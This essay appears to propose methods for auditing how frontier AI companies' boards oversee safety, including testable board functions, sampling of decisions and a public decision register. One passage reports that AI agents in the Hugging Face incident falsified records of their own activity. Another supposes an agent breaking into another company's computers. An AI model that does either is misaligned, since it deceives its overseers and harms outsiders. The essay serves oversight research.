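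*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues (2026), calls for outside auditors to verify developers' claims and judge their practices, with deep access to confidential information. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems (level 1) to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (level 4). Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

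The table compares these proposals with Anthropic's existing arrangements. The last column is a judgement based on each one's scope, because none is mainly about directors.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can examine | Board papers and directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level | One narrow question | Out of reach |
| Anthropic, middle level | More information on agreed subjects | Out of reach unless the agreement includes them |
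| Anthropic, highest level | Roughly what risk-assessment staff can see | Some papers, if those staff have them; no right to question directors |
| Compliance review | Whether the company follows its framework | Only for tasks that the framework gives the board |
| Assurance level 1 | Particular systems, for a limited time | Out of reach |
| Assurance level 2 | The company's claims and practices in more depth | Papers about safety decisions could be relevant; interviews would need agreement |
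| Assurance level 3 | The same, with stronger checks | Papers, and probably directors' accounts to compare with them |
| Assurance level 4 | Continuous checks that resist deception | Both, because the auditor could not take minutes on trust |

### What auditors can still learn about directors

Current assessments mostly do not cover the board. The exceptions are small: Transluce's planned look at release decisions, the accord's commitment to send reports to a committee, and whatever board papers METR's staff come across at Anthropic. Even METR's staff cannot see legally privileged papers. This restriction matters more for directors than for engineers, because lawyers often advise boards on their most sensitive decisions.

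Auditors can still establish what the directors could have known. In the case of the failed virus test, an embedded auditor would probably find the nine failures in a hundred. If staff had drafted the two-page summary on a shared system, the auditor might also find the summary and could then show that it misled the committee. The auditor would not learn whether a director asked about the twelfth test, or why the approval took only twenty minutes.

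An auditor would learn more from repeated assessments. Suppose an auditor reports a serious fault in a company's monitoring and finds the same fault six months later. Managers may have kept the report from the committee, or the directors may have read it and not insisted on a repair. An auditor who sees only the engineering side cannot tell which. But the accord requires the committee to make sure the company fixes such problems, so the arrangement would have failed either way.

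## How an outside audit of the board would work

No outside assessor now at OpenAI or Anthropic is assigned to check whether the directors are doing their jobs. An audit that did this would need board papers, dated records of what the company did, and the right to question directors and staff in private, but little access to the models. No AI developer appears to have had such an audit, so any design for one is untested, but most of it could be drawn from bank supervisors' methods and recent proposals for auditing AI companies.

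A claim such as "the board oversees safety" is too vague to test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make commitments testable. The company, or a firm it hires, breaks each commitment in the safety framework into specific actions that either happened or didn't, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. Most frameworks contain few commitments about directors, so an auditor of the board would have to start from the nine functions instead.

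| Function | Claim to test | Records needed | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the risk limit and approve the framework | The directors approved every change to the limit and knew what they were changing | All versions of the framework, board papers, minutes | Compare each version with the last and trace every change to a vote | A change took effect without a vote, or the papers did not point it out |
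| 2. Review dangerous models | Every model above the set level reached the board before staff put it to use | Decision log, test results, system logs | List the models from the logs and match them to board decisions | One model is missing or came too late |
| 3. Appoint, assess, pay and remove the chief executive | The directors judge the chief executive on safety as well as growth, and could replace that person | Pay terms, yearly assessments, succession plan, interviews | Recalculate the bonus for a year with a long safety delay; ask the planned successor about serving after a dismissal | The delay alone cuts the bonus, or nobody has agreed to take over |
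| 4. Secure unfiltered information | Serious results and warnings reach the directors unaltered | Incident reports, full test results, drafts of board papers, interviews without management | Follow a sample of warnings from the person who raised them to the board | A warning stopped on the way, or a summary hid it |
| 5. Approve direction and compute | The board approved each large contract before signature, with conditions for stopping | Contracts, payment records, board papers | Trace the largest payments back to a vote; ask what a six-month pause would cost | The signature came first, or nobody had worked out the cost of a pause |
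| 6. Supply expertise and frank advice | Directors can question technical evidence, and they tell managers when a plan is bad | Minutes, advisers' contracts, interviews without management | Give each director old test results without comment and ask which are serious | Nobody picks out the serious results; frankness has no clear test |
| 7. Maintain outside links | Regulators and scientists can take bad news straight to a director | Letters, directors' diaries, the outsiders' own records | Ask outsiders what they raised and trace it to the board | A serious concern never reached a director |
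| 8. Hold the company to its mission | The directors weighed the mission explicitly and excluded anyone with a conflict of interest | Papers on delays and disputed releases, records of who left the room | Compare the reasons given with the evidence the directors had at the time | There are no reasons, or the reasons would justify any release |
| 9. Account truthfully | Public statements match the internal evidence | Public reports, their unredacted versions, the full list of incidents | Compare a sample of statements with the records behind them | An omission would change a reader's mind |

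The auditor should judge each function separately as performed, not performed or not verified. A single overall score would let accurate annual reports make up for a board's failure to see a dangerous model.

Directors who know the tests can prepare for them, and an audit can turn into box-ticking. The auditor can limit this by choosing the sample after the year has ended, using records that neither directors nor managers write, and changing some of the tests each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors set their own criteria instead of checking a company against criteria it has picked. Some box-ticking would still be an improvement, because a board that votes on every dangerous model only to satisfy an auditor at least has the chance to reject each one.

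### Minutes, private talk and lawyers

An outside auditor would naturally start with the board's minutes. Homewood and colleagues class minutes with organisation charts, as evidence of how a company intends to govern itself. They warn that a review limited to such documents gives little assurance, because the reviewer has nothing to compare them with. That slightly understates the value of minutes, which record something the board did, even if lawyers have edited them.

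The auditor should therefore pick a few important decisions and interview everyone involved separately: the engineer who ran the test, the manager who shortened the paper, the directors who read it and the person who carried out the decision. The auditor has to choose the interviewees, and no manager should sit in on anyone else's interview. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the limits on OpenAI's assessors, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

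An audit also gives people a reason to stop writing things down. American directors already hold sessions without minutes, and Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. If the auditor read every message, this would get worse. It seems better to let directors talk in private, as long as the company writes down each decision and the reasons for it before acting. The company should also record who attended each private session and how long it lasted. If the minutes keep showing decisions without papers or questions, the real discussion probably happened elsewhere, and the auditor can ask about it in the interviews.

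Frank advice often leaves no record, even when nobody is hiding anything. The auditor could ask the chief executive and each director, separately, to describe a plan that changed because a director objected. If several of them describe the same argument, it probably took place. But they would all like the board to look useful, and a director who talked the chief executive out of something over dinner may have forgotten it. The auditor will often have to mark this half of the sixth function "not verified", which is better than passing the board on good anecdotes alone.

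Legal privilege is a harder obstacle, because a company can withhold confidential communications in which it sought legal advice. If the auditor is a law firm, its findings can be privileged too. Homewood and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can keep outsiders from seeing what the audit found. Outsiders got only a few paragraphs from WilmerHale's investigation of Sam Altman's dismissal, and none of the evidence.

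The company could instead list every paper it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and general subject. A lawyer who does no other work for the company could check that the papers contain legal advice, and the auditor could report how many of the sampled decisions were affected by the withholding. The company would sometimes have a legitimate reason to withhold papers. American banks can show privileged papers to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, but AI developers appear to have no such protection when showing privileged papers to an auditor.

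### Decisions that never reached the board

Suppose that a developer makes 40 decisions in a year that its own rules send to the board, and that four of them never got there. An auditor with a complete list picks ten at random and looks for the board's decision on each. The auditor misses the problem only if all four are among the 30 decisions left out of the sample. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance of that is

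C(30, 4) / C(40, 4) = 27,405 / 91,390 ≈ 30%.

With a sample of 20, the chance falls to about 5%. But if only one decision had bypassed the board, the sample would miss it half the time, and one dangerous model can do great harm. The auditor should therefore check every decision about a model above the danger level and sample only the rest.

The audit's result depends on who compiles the list. If a manager compiles it from old board agendas, it will contain only the 36 decisions that reached the board. A sample of any size will then miss the decisions that never reached the board, and the auditor will wrongly report that the system works perfectly.

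The auditor needs a second list of decisions, drawn from sources that the people preparing board papers do not control. The auditor can use system logs to find when a training run started and when staff and customers first got access to a model, and payment records to find when a contract began. Suppose this second list contains 30 decisions that should have gone to the board, and 27 of them are also on the company's list of 36. The company's list therefore covers 90% of what the auditor found independently. If it covers the same share of all decisions that should have gone to the board, there were about 36 / 0.9 = 40, and about four are missing from the company's list, including the three the auditor found.

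Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked. The method works if the list and the logs are independent. If someone kept the same decisions out of both, the estimate will be too low.

AI developers' logs are unusually hard to trust because an agent may falsify the record of its own activity. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's finding that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident did this. The paper concludes that the record should come from the system watching the agent and never from the agent. An auditor can also use records held outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills for computing time.

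The auditor should also see every incident report, including those that staff classed as too minor for the board, and test a sample of those as well. Otherwise a company could send every "serious" incident to its directors but keep the number small by classing most incidents as something else. California alleges more than 80 incidents and says OpenAI disclosed 27. An auditor could ask who classified the others and on what grounds.

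Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to such systems. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest reading rooms, limited access for each reviewer and a record of every file reviewers open. An audit of the board can restrict access further because it needs little from the logs. The auditor could write the search, watch an engineer run it, and leave with only the dates and the names of the models and of whoever approved each step.

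### Whether the papers came in time

A decision can reach the board too late for the directors to affect it. For each decision in the sample, the auditor should write down four dates:

- when staff first saw the result or warning behind it
- when the papers reached the directors
- when the directors decided
- when the decision took effect.

The last date is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 June, the directors receive the papers on 20 June and vote on 25 June, and customers get the model on 1 July. The vote came six days before the release but 24 days after internal use began. The auditor has to decide in advance which event counts, and for a dangerous model it should be the first one that creates the risk.

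Only decisions to go ahead need the directors' consent first. An engineer who sees an agent breaking into another company's computers should shut it down and tell the board afterwards.

The auditor should also record how long before each vote the directors received the papers. American directors do roughly 245 hours of board work a year. If they spent all of it on 40 decisions, they would have about six hours for each, including the meeting, so a 300-page report that arrives the evening before a vote is too late. The auditor could set a minimum, such as five working days, and report how often the company missed it, because an average would hide a single important paper that arrived late.

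The delay between the first warning and its appearance in the board papers may be the most revealing thing an auditor could check. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which took two months to understand the first signs of the Hugging Face incident. They think companies should measure such delays routinely, which seems right, since a board cannot act on a warning that has not reached it.

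Serious warnings are rare, so an auditor may have few real ones to time and could run a drill instead. With the agreement of the committee's chair, the auditor could send a simulated alert through the company late on a Friday, then record how long it takes to reach a director and whether anyone with the power to stop the activity would have done so by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

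### What changed because the board asked

Votes reveal little about effect, since directors can improve a proposal before voting for it. For Rosenbacke and colleagues, the figure that says most about control is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. An auditor can find it in four steps:

1. Use the papers, minutes and interviews to find the decisions that a director questioned.
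2. Compare the proposal before the question with the version the board approved.
3. Check whether the company carried out the change, for example by looking for the new safeguard in the running system.
4. Ask the staff who made the change whether they had already planned it.

In a hypothetical audit of 20 decisions, the directors questioned 12 of the proposals. Five of those were changed on paper, and three of the changes were carried out and would not have happened without the directors' questions. The auditor should report all of these numbers. The drop from five to three is a failure of follow-up, which the board could fix by asking for proof that agreed changes were made.

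Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice formally requested a delay. Those requests would be good cases for applying these steps. The auditor would look at what the company did with the extra time. If engineers found and fixed a fault, the committee made the release safer. If the company waited and then released the same model, the delay didn't make the release safer, though the committee may have learned enough to be confident in it.

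A count of zero changes is as ambiguous as a lack of dissenting votes, since managers may have corrected their proposals before the board saw them. Early drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them can help show whether they did. Managers can also inflate the count by putting in a bad clause for the directors to strike out. It is harder to mislead an auditor who reads the drafts and judges how much each change mattered than one who only counts the changes.

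One such test could begin soon. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings on OpenAI's alignment tests. The committee will then have a dated document from someone outside management. Six months later, an auditor could ask which faults the document listed, what the committee asked managers to do about them, and which remained.

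### What the company could publish

Publishing full board papers could help hackers and competitors, but a company can publish a good deal without releasing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three things that any developer could publish now, without waiting for its rivals or a law.

The governance map shows who can stop a training run, a release or a group of running agents, who can overrule that person, and who must be told. Outsiders cannot currently draw a complete map for OpenAI because the contract that defines the Safety and Security Committee's approval right is secret.

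Before acting on an important decision, the company would start an entry for it in the decision register. The entry would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see only that the entry exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and how it turned out. An independent supervisor would hold the evidence and the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. If the company withheld anything else, it would have to say why and for how long.

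A public entry might read: "Continue training model X. Owner: [name], head of research. Papers to the board 3 March, vote 10 March, effective 12 March. Challenged; approved with one added safeguard. Test results withheld for a year for security reasons." A competitor would learn almost nothing from it beyond what a product launch would reveal. An auditor could confirm every date, and outsiders could see whether the board voted before or after the company acted.

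The third item is how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. The company would also publish a rule about what must be complete before it takes the next step. If a review takes eight weeks and the company starts the next model after six, unanswered questions pile up into what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt".

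These two numbers are the least useful of the proposals for judging a board. As Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, the length of a review doesn't show how good it was, and a company can make its figures look better by counting building time from a later date than it really began. The rule about the next step is more useful, because an auditor can check whether the company broke it and whether the directors agreed.

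Nobody has tried the scheme at an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors, but describe these as illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. They admit that naming individuals may lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. For a decision by the whole board, publishing the number of votes on each side might be wiser than naming directors, who already hesitate to dissent in front of colleagues.

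A register shows that someone made a decision but need not explain why. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, call on AI developers to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would have fixed terms, and the company could not withdraw the funding and would have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation. In July, before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust "operates in near-total opacity".

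The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Adopting a recommendation "in part" can mean making a very small change, and the figure does not show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway. The Oversight Board has an easier job, because it can usually discuss a post without telling anyone how to do something dangerous.

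A safety committee could publish its reasons without anyone having to create a new body. It could write, for example, "We approved the release because the safeguard failed in fewer than one attempt in a hundred." That reveals no method of attack, and outside researchers could later show that it was wrong. If the committee instead wrote "We approved the release because it serves our mission," readers would notice that nobody could ever prove the claim wrong.

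The auditor should write the public summary of the audit and list in it what the company refused to provide. Transluce plans to disclose which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public "meta-transparency". Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators.

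### Who should commission the audit

Whoever commissions the audit chooses the auditor, sets the questions and receives the answers. Six kinds of body could plausibly do it.

| Who commissions | Independence from the directors | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Low, since it picks its own judge | Complete if it wishes, including privileged papers | It can keep an awkward report to itself |
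| Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation | Medium for the trust; low for the Foundation, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Good, since each can replace directors who refuse | The audit would also judge its own choice of directors |
| A state attorney general | High | Subpoenas and court orders | Slow, and companies answer as defendants |
| A regulator, such as New York's new office or the EU's AI Office | High | Legal powers to demand documents | No record of examining AI developers' boards |
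| A stock exchange | Medium, since listed companies pay it fees | Whatever it makes a condition of listing | It has no hold over OpenAI, which is not listed |
| An insurer | Medium, since it wants to avoid losses but also to keep the customer | Whatever it makes a condition of cover | It cares about losses it would have to pay for |

An audit that the board commissions is still useful, because directors may admit more to an auditor they chose and can act on the findings at once. But Commonwealth Bank's directors thought they were doing well until someone else read their papers, so outsiders should treat such an audit as advice to the board, not as proof that the board is doing its job.

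Insurers have paid for directors' failures, including $237.5 million in the Boeing case, and they can raise premiums without waiting for a court ruling. But they would focus mainly on the losses they insure, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. They might also exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

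A regulator is the best choice in the long run, because it can come back every year and the company cannot dismiss it. The law is moving slowly in that direction. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that giving auditors access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation, and that the governor of Illinois has signed a bill on the subject, SB 315. It is unclear whether any state will use such access to examine directors as well as models.

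How auditors are paid needs as much care as who commissions them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a pooled fund for an independent body that would judge developers' public answers, with no contributor providing more than 20% of the money. A similar fund could pay for board audits. The 20% cap would require at least five contributors, which is possible if large investors contribute alongside developers. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people can move between jobs at auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, as the United States has for financial auditors.

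Someone outside the company must also have the right to settle disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can take the matter to the SSC. That is sensible for an audit of a model, but in an audit of the board it would let directors decide what the auditor may learn about them.

No single type of firm has all the necessary skills, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining two. They judge that the big accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while specialists such as METR and Apollo have the opposite strengths. An audit of directors would also benefit from including a former bank supervisor, who has watched boards at work.

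The team also needs enough time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. AI could help an auditor of the board find the relevant documents among thousands, but a person should read every document in the sample.

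A full audit every year or two, with a shorter one after a serious incident, would probably be enough, since boards change more slowly than models. An internal audit team could keep the second list of decisions up to date between audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such teams can cover a company's governance as well as its models, and can keep monitoring the systems as they change.

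An outside audit could happen in two ways before any regulator is ready. California could include an audit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in a settlement with the company, and could set the questions itself. At Anthropic, the trustees could choose an auditor, say that they expect the four directors they elect to cooperate, and decline to re-elect any who refuse. That would not bind the three other directors, but the auditor could still see the papers that all seven directors received.
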